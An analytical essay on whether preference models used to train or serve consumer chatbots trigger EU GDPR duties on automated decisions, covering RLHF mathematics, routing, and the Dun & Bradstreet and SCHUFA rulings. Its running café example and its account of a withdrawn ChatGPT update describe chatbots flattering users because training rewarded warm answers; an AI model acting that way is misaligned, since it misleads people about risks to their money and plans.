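# Should preference models in consumer AI face the transparency duties of automated decisions?

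## What a preference model is and where it acts in a chatbot

A preference model, also called a reward model, is a machine-learning model that scores a chatbot's answer by how much people would favour it or how well it meets a written standard. Companies use the scores to train the assistant, the model that users talk to, to produce high-scoring answers more often. A company can also compute scores while a user waits and use them to select what the user gets.

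Laws in the European Union and several other places give people rights against automated decisions, which are decisions a machine makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. Someone refused credit or a job this way may have a right to notice that the system is in use and to an explanation of the result. Some of these laws also require an audit by someone other than the team that built the system. Do companies that offer chatbots to the public owe the same duties for their preference models under current law, and should they? The answers to these two questions may differ.

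Suppose a phone company's software scores a woman's credit record and turns her down for a contract. She knows she was refused, and the reason is in her own file. Then she shows a chatbot her plan to open a café, and it tells her the plan is brilliant. The chatbot may tend to give such praise because a preference model scored warm answers slightly higher during training, which ended before she wrote to it. Bad advice about a café could cost her much more than a phone contract, but nobody refused her anything, the scores were for answers to other prompts, and she has no way of knowing that anyone computed them.

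### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to train an assistant with a preference model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes each stage of the method. To collect the preference data it relies on, developers most often have an annotator, a person paid to compare or grade answers, read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that developers work this way because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can tell a better answer from a worse one far more easily than they can write a good one themselves.

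Some annotators compare answers on a five-point scale, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. Before training, developers mostly discard the degree of preference and keep only which answer won. Users also contribute, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or by choosing between two drafts shown side by side, though some companies use those clicks only to compare models and never train on them. Software can also build pairs without a human judge, for example by pairing a correct solution to a maths problem with a wrong one. A winning answer has only been ranked above the one it was paired with, and both may be false.

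The preference model itself is usually a language model to which engineers have added a final layer that outputs a single number. To get from wins and losses to numbers, they use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

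Say the preference model gives a score of 1.2 to an answer that praises the café plan and 0.4 to an answer that lists its risks. The difference is 0.8, $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.45, and 1 divided by 1.45 is about 0.69. The model therefore predicts that a judge would prefer the first answer about 69% of the time.

Fitting works backwards from annotators' choices to the scores. For each pair of answers, the training program calculates the probability that the current scores assign to the annotator's actual choice and uses its negative logarithm as a penalty. The penalty is 0.37 if she chose the praise and 1.17 if she chose the risks, and the larger penalty makes the program adjust the model's weights by more. After training on many comparisons, the model can score answers no annotator has seen.

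The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%, so a score of 1.2 means nothing unless it is compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. A credit score, by contrast, places an applicant on a scale that the lender uses for everyone.

The formula also assumes that judges who mostly prefer A to B and B to C will mostly prefer A to C, but real judges sometimes do not. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that preferences also drift over time and depend on how the question is framed, and that the single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone and length as well as the annotator's culture and the screen layout. In *Lecture 2*, he calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

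### From scores to the assistant's behaviour

With the preference model in hand, developers have the assistant write answers to a stock of prompts, score the answers, and adjust the assistant's weights to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the assistant in training, $x$ a prompt, $y$ an answer and $r$ the preference model's score. The first term is the average score, which rewards the assistant for answers the preference model rates highly. The second term measures how far the assistant's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the original model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this. Without that penalty, the assistant could learn to produce strange text that the preference model mistakenly scores highly.

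The size of $\beta$ can greatly change how often the assistant gives each answer, even when the preference model stays the same. In the mathematical ideal, the trained assistant writes each answer with its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the original model wrote each of the two café answers half the time, then with $\beta$ at 1 the trained assistant gives the praise 69% of the time, in line with the judges. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of praise become $e^{8}$, roughly 3,000 to one, so the assistant almost never mentions the risks, although 31% of the judgments favoured hearing about them. Real training runs stop short of this ideal, but they shift the answers in the same direction.

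Rejection sampling is a cruder method. The assistant writes ten to thirty or more answers to each prompt, the preference model scores them, and developers train the assistant further on only the highest-scoring answers. Lambert gives Meta's Llama 2 Chat and early Anthropic work as examples of its use.

### Methods that strain the definition

A legislator who wanted to regulate "reward models" would run into direct preference optimisation, which dispenses with the separate model. The objective above has a solution, and one can turn that solution round to express the score through the assistant's own probabilities:

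$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. When developers put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, $c(x)$ cancels because the formula uses only differences between scores, and they can fit the assistant to the annotators' choices in one step. The same comparisons shape the same behaviour, but nobody builds a separate scoring model that an inspector could ask to see. Anyone who holds the weights of both the assistant and the original model can still calculate a score. A duty that applied to preference data would therefore cover this method, while one that applied only to a separate scoring model would not.

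Developers can also use an AI grader, a general language model instructed to judge answers, often against a rubric (a written list of weighted criteria). An AI grader is still a preference model, since it scores answers by a written standard. Lambert reports that these graders tend to do worse on tests than purpose-trained preference models, but that developers use them widely because they cost less to set up. A rubric also seems to help transparency, because a person can read it.

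How much of the scoring a rubric reveals depends on where the rubric came from. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that general rubrics written by people predicted human preferences hardly better than chance. When a model trained on human preferences wrote a new rubric for each query, the rubrics matched about 65% of held-out comparisons. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which covers systems that handle images as well as text, a verifier tests whether a draft rubric leads back to the answer people preferred, and the method revises or discards rubrics that fail.

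The closest case to ordinary consumer use is *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers emotional-support conversations. Its generator writes a rubric for each dialogue and receives one reward when the rubric ranks the preferred reply higher, and another when its weights reflect the kinds of support in that reply. In these systems, the written standard comes from preference data. An outsider can read it to learn what the grader looks for, but not whose choices determined those criteria.

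Automatic checks can provide a reward without using preferences. A program tests whether a maths answer is right or whether code runs, and the result serves as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, contrasts these correctness-based rewards with the learned preference model at the centre of Lambert's book, and describes the newer wave as being about "a different judge". This method works only where there is something to check. Lambert writes that developers use preferences when no right answer exists, such as when judging which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. The café conversation is one of these cases. If anything, automatic checks limit preference models to the part of a chatbot's behaviour that ordinary users notice most.

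### How far leading assistants still rely on them

The most informative statement from a large developer is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. It describes training with reward signals that carry different weights. They cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec (the company's published account of intended behaviour), and whether users like them. The last of these is a preference by any definition. The others could come from preference models, AI graders or automatic checks, and OpenAI does not say which.

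The 2026 documents give less detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company still engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. It also says that the later stages of training aim at the values in the company's constitution for Claude, a written standard. The card's account of training doesn't explain how the workers' choices and the constitution combine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card lists information from users and human trainers among the training data. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning without mentioning a preference model, while the overview credits better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning". Grading could mean any of the methods above.

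Spending is indirect evidence of how preference data is used. Lambert puts a small contract for human preference data at about $500,000, for perhaps six weeks of deliveries. He also reports that Arena, a company that grew out of a public website where people compare chatbots, reached revenue of about $100 million a year in 2026, about eight months after it began selling such comparisons to businesses. That revenue shows demand for measuring preferences, not necessarily for training on them. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

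At least some leading assistants still use people's comparisons, alongside other signals. Only the companies know whether they use a separate preference model and how much weight it carries. That makes the architecture an awkward starting point for a legal analysis, and it is better to start with where and when the scores are used.

### Training, serving and the single user

Every use described so far happens during training. The scores change the assistant's weights before release, and no preference model runs when the woman asks about her café. The company could delete the preference model the day before launch, and she would get the same answer.

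At serving time, a preference model's scores select something while she waits. In the simplest form, best-of-N sampling, the assistant drafts several answers, a preference model scores them, and the product shows the one with the highest score. Lambert notes that this follows the same procedure as rejection sampling but does not change the assistant's weights. If the two café answers are the only drafts, the product always shows the praise, which scores 1.2. Here the preference model scores answers to her own question at an identifiable moment, and she does not see the other draft because of those scores.

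Routing is the other form, and it has been used in a consumer product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a router that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included when users switched models, how often they preferred particular responses, and measured correctness. Data about users' preferences therefore helped determine which model replied to them, although the router did not strictly score answers, since it chose a model before any answer existed.

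OpenAI has changed this arrangement several times. In December 2025 it removed the router for free users and subscribers on its $5 plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which cites WIRED. During 2026 automatic switching became an option in a settings menu. Many users had found the original system opaque, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* later said that ChatGPT could again move requests from the fast model to the reasoning model automatically, unless users turned this off. By late November 2026, most paying users chose a thinking level themselves, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Business customers still have a setting for automatic extra thinking. ChatGPT may also move people to another model when they reach a usage limit,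 which is unrelated to preference.

Not every router uses preferences. In September 2025 Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, announced tests of a system that moves sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, message by message. Nothing in his statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, indicates that the system uses preference scores.

A personalised preference model takes a prompt and an answer, as an ordinary one does, plus information about an individual user, such as her past ratings, and predicts what she in particular would favour. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, but the two café answers could now score 0.4 and 1.2 for a user who has always rewarded bluntness, and 1.2 and 0.4 for her neighbour. A company could use these scores to rank drafts while a user waits or to train a version of the assistant for her alone.

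ChatGPT already offers personality presets and tone controls, which let the user state what she wants. A personalised preference model instead infers this from her behaviour, and it may infer something she would not have said about herself, for instance that she comes back more often after praise.

When a company says that it has "deployed" a preference model, it may mean that it released an assistant trained with the help of one, that it runs one on live requests, or that it maintains one that models each customer. In the first case, nothing from the woman with the café plan goes into the scores. In the second, her question does, and in the third, her question and a record of her past behaviour both do.

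## What European data protection law requires of automated decisions

A chatbot user may want to know whether a company scores answers, or why she got one answer rather than another. A regulator may want to examine the scoring system. Laws on automated decisions address these demands with different duties, each of which gives information to different people.

| Duty | What the company must do or allow | Who receives it |
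|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell people that a system is in use and what it is for | Everyone whose data the system uses |
| Explanation | Tell a person how a particular result about her came about | The person concerned |
| Right to contest | Let a person dispute a result before a human who can change it | The person concerned |
| Audit | Let someone other than the team that built the system examine it against a stated standard | The regulator or client who ordered it, and the public only if they publish it |
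| Public disclosure | Publish an account of the system | Anyone, including journalists and competitors |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, provides for notice, explanation and a right to contest automated decisions. It does not require companies to commission outside audits or publish how their systems work. Regulators can investigate, though, and Article 58 entitles them to all the information they need. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. It also reviews new AI products before launch if companies volunteer them, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). Its staff could therefore learn about a preference model long before users do, and users might never hear of it.

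Some GDPR duties apply whenever a company uses personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person. These duties cover preference data even if the preference model makes no decisions. Other duties apply only when a machine makes an important decision about someone.

### Duties that apply to any personal data

When a company collects data from a person, Article 13 requires it to tell her at that moment what it will use the data for, on what legal ground, who else will receive them and how long it will keep them. If it later wants to use them for another purpose, it must tell her first. Article 14 imposes similar duties for data that come from elsewhere. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) noted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that this includes data a company generates about someone. Under Article 15, anyone can ask a company whether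 it holds data about her and get a copy. Article 21 lets her object to some uses.

If the woman with the café plan clicks the thumbs-up button under the chatbot's praise, that click may be personal data. The closest authority is *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), which arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular Español in 2017. Former shareholders and creditors sent comments on compensation to an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, which passed them to the consultancy Deloitte under codes instead of names. A lower court ruled that the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU bodies, should have examined the comments' content, purpose or effects before treating them as information about the people who wrote them. The CJEU set that ruling aside. According to a summary by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, the CJEU reasoned that opinions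 are "necessarily closely linked" to the person who holds them.

The case concerned written comments and arose under a sister law to the GDPR that covers EU bodies. But a rating is also an opinion, so the reasoning probably extends to ratings wherever the company can tell who gave them. A rating is useless for training without the answer it refers to, and the answer makes little sense without the prompt. A company that trains on her rating therefore has to keep at least part of the conversation, in which she may have described her savings, her health or her business partner's debts.

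Under Article 13 of the GDPR, a company should tell a user whether it trains on her ratings and conversations. She can't work this out from the rating button, since some companies use ratings only to compare models. If a company collected ratings for that purpose and then decided to train a preference model on them, it would have to inform her first. She can also use an Article 15 request to get a copy of her ratings and conversations and find out what the company uses them for.

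A user can ask to see her past ratings, any profile the company builds from them, and the notes that some chatbots keep about her between conversations, such as a note that she likes encouragement. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's "personal preferences", so it covers personalised preference models. But profiling does not by itself trigger the stricter rules on automated decisions.

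Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a user who rates an answer to her data and the purpose of its processing. It doesn't entitle her to learn how her rating, one among millions, changed the preference model's scores, because that is neither her data nor the purpose. She also can't use it to learn about the ratings that shaped the answer she received, because other people supplied those ratings and hold the rights over them. When preference data is used for training, the GDPR therefore gives information mostly to the people who contributed the data and hardly any to the people who use the resulting assistant.

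### Annotators' records

Many of those contributors are annotators, who have their own rights. A company or its contractor may hold an annotator's choices, her written reasons for them, and figures on her speed and how often she agrees with colleagues. The Law Society of Ireland's *CJEU ruling knock-on for subject-access requests* notes that the Banco Popular ruling has implications for access requests where work emails contain personal views. An annotator's reasons for preferring one answer seem similar.

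Turki (2026) notes in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* that Uber drivers used such requests to defend their rights as workers. An annotator who stopped receiving tasks might make one to see the figures kept on her.

A contractor could replace names with codes before it delivers the comparisons, so that the developer cannot link them to anyone. The annotator would then have to send her request to the contractor. In the Banco Popular case, the CJEU assessed the duty to inform from the data collector's position at the time of collection, so the contractor would still have to tell her who receives her data. Annotators outside the EU may have none of these rights, depending on where the companies they work for are established.

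### Whether a preference model can hold personal data

If the woman objects under Article 21, she must give reasons relating to her own situation. The company must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh her interests. Stopping would keep her ratings out of the next round of training, but the effect on a preference model already trained on them depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.

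In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, so people's rights under the GDPR do not apply to the model itself. But five months later, the European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national regulators sit, advised in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", and that regulators should assess each claim of anonymity case by case (EDPB, 2024). The Opinion leaves plenty of room for disagreement and contains "may" or "might" 161 times, according to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, which also reports Hamburg's position.

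The Opinion does contain a test for whether a model is anonymous. According to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, a model passes only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from it, directly or probabilistically, and the likelihood of someone obtaining such data by querying it are both insignificant. The Board was not thinking of preference models in particular. But its term "development" covers every stage before deployment, as CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* explains, and that includes the stage at which developers train and use a preference model.

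An ordinary preference model seems fairly unlikely to reveal personal data in response to queries, because it returns only a number and the person querying it has to supply the text. A determined attacker could still submit several versions of a sentence about someone and look for one with an odd score, which might hint that this version was in the training data. Extraction of personal data from the weights is harder to rule out. The underlying language model may have memorised text before anyone collected ratings, and adding a new final layer does not remove what is stored in the other layers. A data protection authority would want test results on both risks.

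A personalised preference model uses a record of each user, and that record is personal data even if the shared weights turn out to be anonymous.

If the weights are not anonymous, the rights of access, objection and erasure could in principle apply to the preference model itself. But it is difficult to remove one person's influence from trained weights, or to find it and give her a copy. The Board left automated decisions and profiling outside the Opinion's scope, so the Opinion does not clarify the stricter duties.

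### The Council's clause on AI training

A company needs a legal ground for every use of personal data, and consent is only one option. Article 6(1)(f) also allows uses that serve a company's legitimate interests, unless the person's interests or rights outweigh them. AI companies already rely on this ground often, although its use for training has been legally contested, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). If the ground does cover training, a company can train a preference model on ratings and conversations without first asking users for consent.

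In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to write this into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The proposal kept the weighing of interests and added an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor saw no need for the new clause, according to a summary of positions in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. By April the member states had explicitly opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In June Denmark complained that with the clause removed it was hard to see any real simplification for AI, in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026).

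The Council, which represents the member states' governments, restored the clause as a new Article 88bis in the negotiating position it announced on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's summary, the article would allow companies to use personal data to develop and operate AI systems and models on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f).

noyb, the Austrian privacy group that Max Schrems founded, calls this "digital expropriation". noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the text would make any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including data people typed into chats decades ago and data about people who never dealt with an AI company. The group also objects that the safeguards named in the clause, including Article 21, would apply even without it.

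The Council describes its work more modestly, saying it introduced "clarifications on the lawful ground for processing personal data" and on the need to maintain appropriate safeguards, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Helen McEntee, the Irish foreign minister, promised "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

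On the central point, noyb seems to overstate its case. The clause refers to Article 6(1)(f), which includes the weighing of interests, so KIberblick's reading that the weighing still applies seems more natural. A company would still have to show that its interest in training on a person's conversations outweighs that person's interests, though a regulator might find it harder to refuse once the legislator has named AI training as a legitimate interest.

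The criticism of the safeguards is stronger. Article 21 already applies to all processing on this ground. KIberblick reports that the Council would extend it to AI processing on every legal ground, which would add a little protection, for instance when a company relies on its contract with the user. But the Council seems to have dropped the unconditional right to object. Under the Commission's version, the woman with the café plan could have kept her conversations out of training just by objecting. Under the Council's, she would have to explain why her situation makes the use objectionable, and the company could answer that its grounds are compelling.

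A narrower exception covers conversations about health. KIberblick reports that companies could not deliberately collect such data for training, but that it could be present incidentally. A company that found it would have to delete it or, where that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This could matter a good deal for chatbot logs, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses without being asked.

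The Council also wants to relax the ordinary duties. The Brussels Times lists changes to how organisations handle "unfounded or excessive" requests and to information duties in some "low risk" situations. KIberblick notes that the Council's announcement does not specify how far companies could go in refusing access. Turki reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights, so annotators have reason to watch these changes too.

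None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. However, noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI clause. Negotiations start once the European Parliament settles its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. For now, a company that trains on ratings without consent must defend its legitimate interest under the existing text.

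### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

The GDPR sets stricter rules for decisions that a machine makes alone and that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. Article 22 restricts these decisions. If a company makes one because it is necessary for a contract or because the person explicitly consented, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. Articles 13 and 14 require the company to volunteer "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decision's significance and likely consequences for the person. Article 15 lets the person request the same information.

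Lawyers disagreed for years over whether these words gave people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The CJEU ruled on the question in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract costing 10 euros a month.

A mobile operator refused a contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she could not afford it. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had. In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency because the information it had given CK did not let her understand how it had reached her score. The agency had sent her the score and told her that it had given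 certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

That decision became final, but CK still received no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, rejected her application, finding that the agency had already disclosed enough. She sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to help it determine exactly what the agency had to disclose.

The expert wanted CK to have the personal data behind each factor in the score, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. She had good reason to check it, because the information the agency had sent her showed very good credit standing, while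 the phone company had acted on an unfavorable assessment.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires. The judges noted that the word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in the Dutch version and "important" in the Polish, and decided that these senses complement one another. They also reasoned that the information is meant to help a person contest a decision, which she cannot sensibly do without understanding the reasons for it. Article 15 therefore gives her "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced in her case. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in reaching that result.

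The word "actually" mattered to CK because it meant the agency could not satisfy her with a general account of equal weights if the real assessment had worked differently. If the Vienna court confirmed that the two results differed, the agency would have to explain why.

The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, however. CK should be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how, and she could use her ordinary right to a copy to check whether those data were correct. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would meet the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough for the person who has to use it. A company must explain its system even when the system is complex.

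The judges suggested that the Vienna court might find it a sufficient explanation for the agency to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, she might learn that she would have got the contract if she had lived longer at her address.

If this duty applied to a preference model, a company could not meet it by sending a user the Bradley–Terry formula and two scores. The suggested explanation, which tells her what would have changed the result, works well for a personalised preference model. The company could tell her that she would have seen the draft listing the risks of her café if she had not rewarded encouragement in the past. If an ordinary preference model ranked drafts while she waited, the company could vary only what she typed, and if the model was used during training, there might be no data of hers to vary.

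The agency's trade secret claim remained to be decided. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case. A company that considers information secret must instead give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person requesting access and decides how much she gets to see. The outcome should not be that she learns nothing. Staff of data protection authorities are bound by professional secrecy during and after their employment, so an authority can examine a scoring formula without disclosing it to the company's competitors.

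## Whether scoring an answer is a decision about a person

CK, the woman in the phone contract case, had a right to an explanation because a machine had made a decision about her. A chatbot user who wants to know why she got one answer rather than another must first show that the same thing happened to her. Leaving aside whether the effect is significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR, the argument that a preference model makes automated decisions about users needs four premises:

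1. The preference model's score determines which answer the user gets.
2. Determining an answer is a decision.
3. No human is meaningfully involved.
4. The decision concerns the person who receives the answer.

If any of these is false, Article 22 does not apply, however bad the answer was.

Article 22 also does more than give people information. Scholars disagreed for years over whether it is a right that people have to invoke or a prohibition that binds companies from the start. Mike (2026) explains in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that the CJEU settled this in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment by treating the article as a prohibition with exceptions. Even if nobody complains, a company that makes these decisions must therefore show that they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

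### Influence over the answer

Suppose the chatbot drafts several answers about the café plan and shows the woman the one with the highest score, so the score determines which answer she sees. If each draft is equally likely to praise the plan or list its risks, and praise always scores higher, she sees the risks only when every draft lists them. She gets praise 75% of the time with two drafts, 94% with four, and more than 99% with eight.

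Using a preference model in training can have an even stronger effect than using it at serving time, as in the earlier example with $\beta$ at 0.1, so the strength of the influence does not distinguish the two uses. They differ because in training nobody ever scores an answer to her, and the company may not know how much of the praise is due to the preference model.

The first premise holds when a preference model is used at serving time. When it is used in training, the premise holds only in the loose sense in which a medical school's examiners determine what its graduates tell their patients. The examiners influence that advice, but they don't decide what a particular patient hears.

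### Decisions and human involvement

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, part of the explanatory text before the articles, says a decision may include a "measure", and in *SCHUFA* the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score. In their 2017 guidelines, EU regulators refer to "the decision to present targeted advertising", although they consider that it usually has no significant effect. By that reasoning, choosing between two drafts about someone's café is probably a decision too.

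If scoring an answer counts as a decision, so might many routine software choices, such as a map picking a route or a search engine picking ten links. It would be odd for the law to prohibit these by default. The requirement of a significant effect excludes most of them. But some awkward cases would remain, because the conversations most likely to affect people seriously include those about health. Article 22 bars decisions based on health data unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows them for reasons of substantial public interest. A company might then need explicit consent before its software could choose between two drafts about a user's diabetes. To avoid that result, a court might read "decision" more narrowly.

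Mike distinguishes not being selected in a single transaction from an assessment that changes a person's position in a system, as when software flags or downranks someone and so limits their future opportunities. He uses this distinction to decide which effects are significant, but it could also help here. When the chatbot discards the list of risks, it rejects a draft and leaves the woman's standing with the company unchanged.

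The premise about human involvement is easier to establish. Nobody at the company reads the drafts before she sees one. Annotators and engineers helped set the standard, as people did for CK's credit score, but what counts is whether someone considers the individual case. According to Mike, even human review of the case is not enough if the reviewer merely approves the output, without criteria for interpreting it or authority to depart from it. An annotator who never saw the question is much less involved in the decision than that reviewer.

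The user can decide whether to open the café, but she can't review the choice of draft because she never sees the alternative. If a company argued that she is the human involved because she can ignore the chatbot, it would be right only about the first decision. It would be right about the second too if the product showed her both drafts and let her pick.

### The analogy with SCHUFA

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for a person called OQ in the judgment, and the lender then refused OQ a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions.

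The CJEU disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The referring German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain anything, and the lender usually could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

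Similarly, a preference model computes a score, an assistant produces what the person sees, and the reasons for that output lie mostly in the preference model. A product that always shows the highest-scoring draft draws on the score in all cases, not just almost all. Even the reference to a contract arguably fits, since the company carries out its contract with the user by answering her.

But SCHUFA's score predicted how likely OQ was to repay a debt, whereas the 1.2 for the praise is a prediction about a text, that judges would probably prefer it to another one. It does not measure whether the woman is reliable, ill or good at running cafés.

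SCHUFA kept a record of an identified person and gave that person a score, which lenders then used to decide how to treat them. Here the score is attached to a draft, and the company can discard it as soon as the answer appears. This difference matters more than the fact that anyone who typed her question would get the same scores. That fact isn't quite enough to distinguish the cases, because anyone with OQ's credit record would also have got OQ's score.

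The worry about a gap in protection is also weaker for chatbots. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and the CJEU had to prevent each from shifting responsibility to the other. A chatbot company usually runs both the preference model and the assistant, so a user could treat the choice of draft as the company's own decision and ask the company for its reasons. She would need the *SCHUFA* rule mainly if the company bought its scores from someone else.

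The wording of Article 22 still supports a serious reply. The article requires that a person be subject to a decision whose effects concern or affect her, but it does not explicitly require that the decision evaluate her. The scores may depend on personal data in the woman's question. If she mentions that she already owes €40,000, the preference model may score the list of risks higher than it otherwise would. A lawyer could argue that the company has then used her data to determine how it treats her, which is what the article is about.

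The narrower reading seems more natural, though. Recital 71 describes a decision "evaluating personal aspects relating to him or her", and its examples are an online credit application and online recruitment. In both, the software evaluates the applicant. An ordinary preference model scores an answer, taking into account what the user wrote.

### Six cases

The table applies these tests to six uses of software in or around a chatbot. The CJEU has not ruled on a preference model, so the confidence figures are rough estimates of how likely it would be to agree with each verdict, regardless of the size of the effect.

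| Case | What the system assesses | Is there a decision about a person? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preference model used only in training | Answers to other prompts | No | 95% |
| Best of several drafts at serving time | Drafts of an answer to the user | Probably not | 75% |
| A router that picks the model | The user's request | Probably not | 70% |
| A preference model fitted to one user | Drafts, in light of a record of the user | Probably | 75% |
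| An age estimate that changes what a user may see | The user | Yes | 95% |
| An assistant whose applicant ranking an employer follows | The applicants | Yes, the ranking | 90% |

A preference model used only in training produces no score that relates to the user or to anything she wrote. *SCHUFA* requires a score about the person, so she can't rely on it by arguing that the assistant draws strongly on the model's scores. Some doubt remains because a court might treat training and answering as a single process.

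Ranking drafts at serving time meets the tests of influence and human involvement, and probably the broad definition of a decision. It most likely is not a decision about a person, because the score is about a text. This conclusion is less certain than the one for training, because the system processes the user's own words when it chooses a draft, and because Article 22 might cover the reply about her debts.

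A router's choice of model looks more like a decision about a service than the choice of a draft does, because a user might care about getting a more capable or faster model. OpenAI's 2025 router learned partly from user preferences, but if such a router uses only the request, it sorts questions rather than people. It would be sorting people if it also used a user's history, for instance by sending those who rarely complain to a cheaper model. The separate system that OpenAI tested for sensitive and emotional conversations also comes closer to making decisions about people, since software can hardly detect distress in a message without inferring something about its writer.

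A preference model fitted to one user still scores drafts, but its scores depend on a profile of that user. A court could nevertheless see this as presentation, like a bookshop's recommendations, rather than a decision about the user.

A user could also cite Mike's proposal that a series of automated steps can together fall under Article 22 if their combined effect on someone's livelihood, credit, services or public benefits is large enough. A chatbot that learned to encourage a café owner might make hundreds of small selections over a year, none of which would matter much alone. The proposal goes further than *SCHUFA*, which concerned a single score, and it is unclear whether the CJEU would adopt it.

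The timing also matters less when the preference model is personal. If the company used the woman's record to train a version of the assistant for her alone, an assessment of her would have shaped the answer even though no preference model ran when she asked her question. That is much closer to *SCHUFA* than ordinary training is.

A user might get an explanation in some countries even without a decision under Article 22. Mike cites research by Metikoš and Ausloos, who found that national courts disagree on whether the right to information about a system's logic applies only to Article 22 decisions or more widely. Under the wider reading, a user with a personalised preference model would have a good chance of getting an explanation, because the company profiles her.

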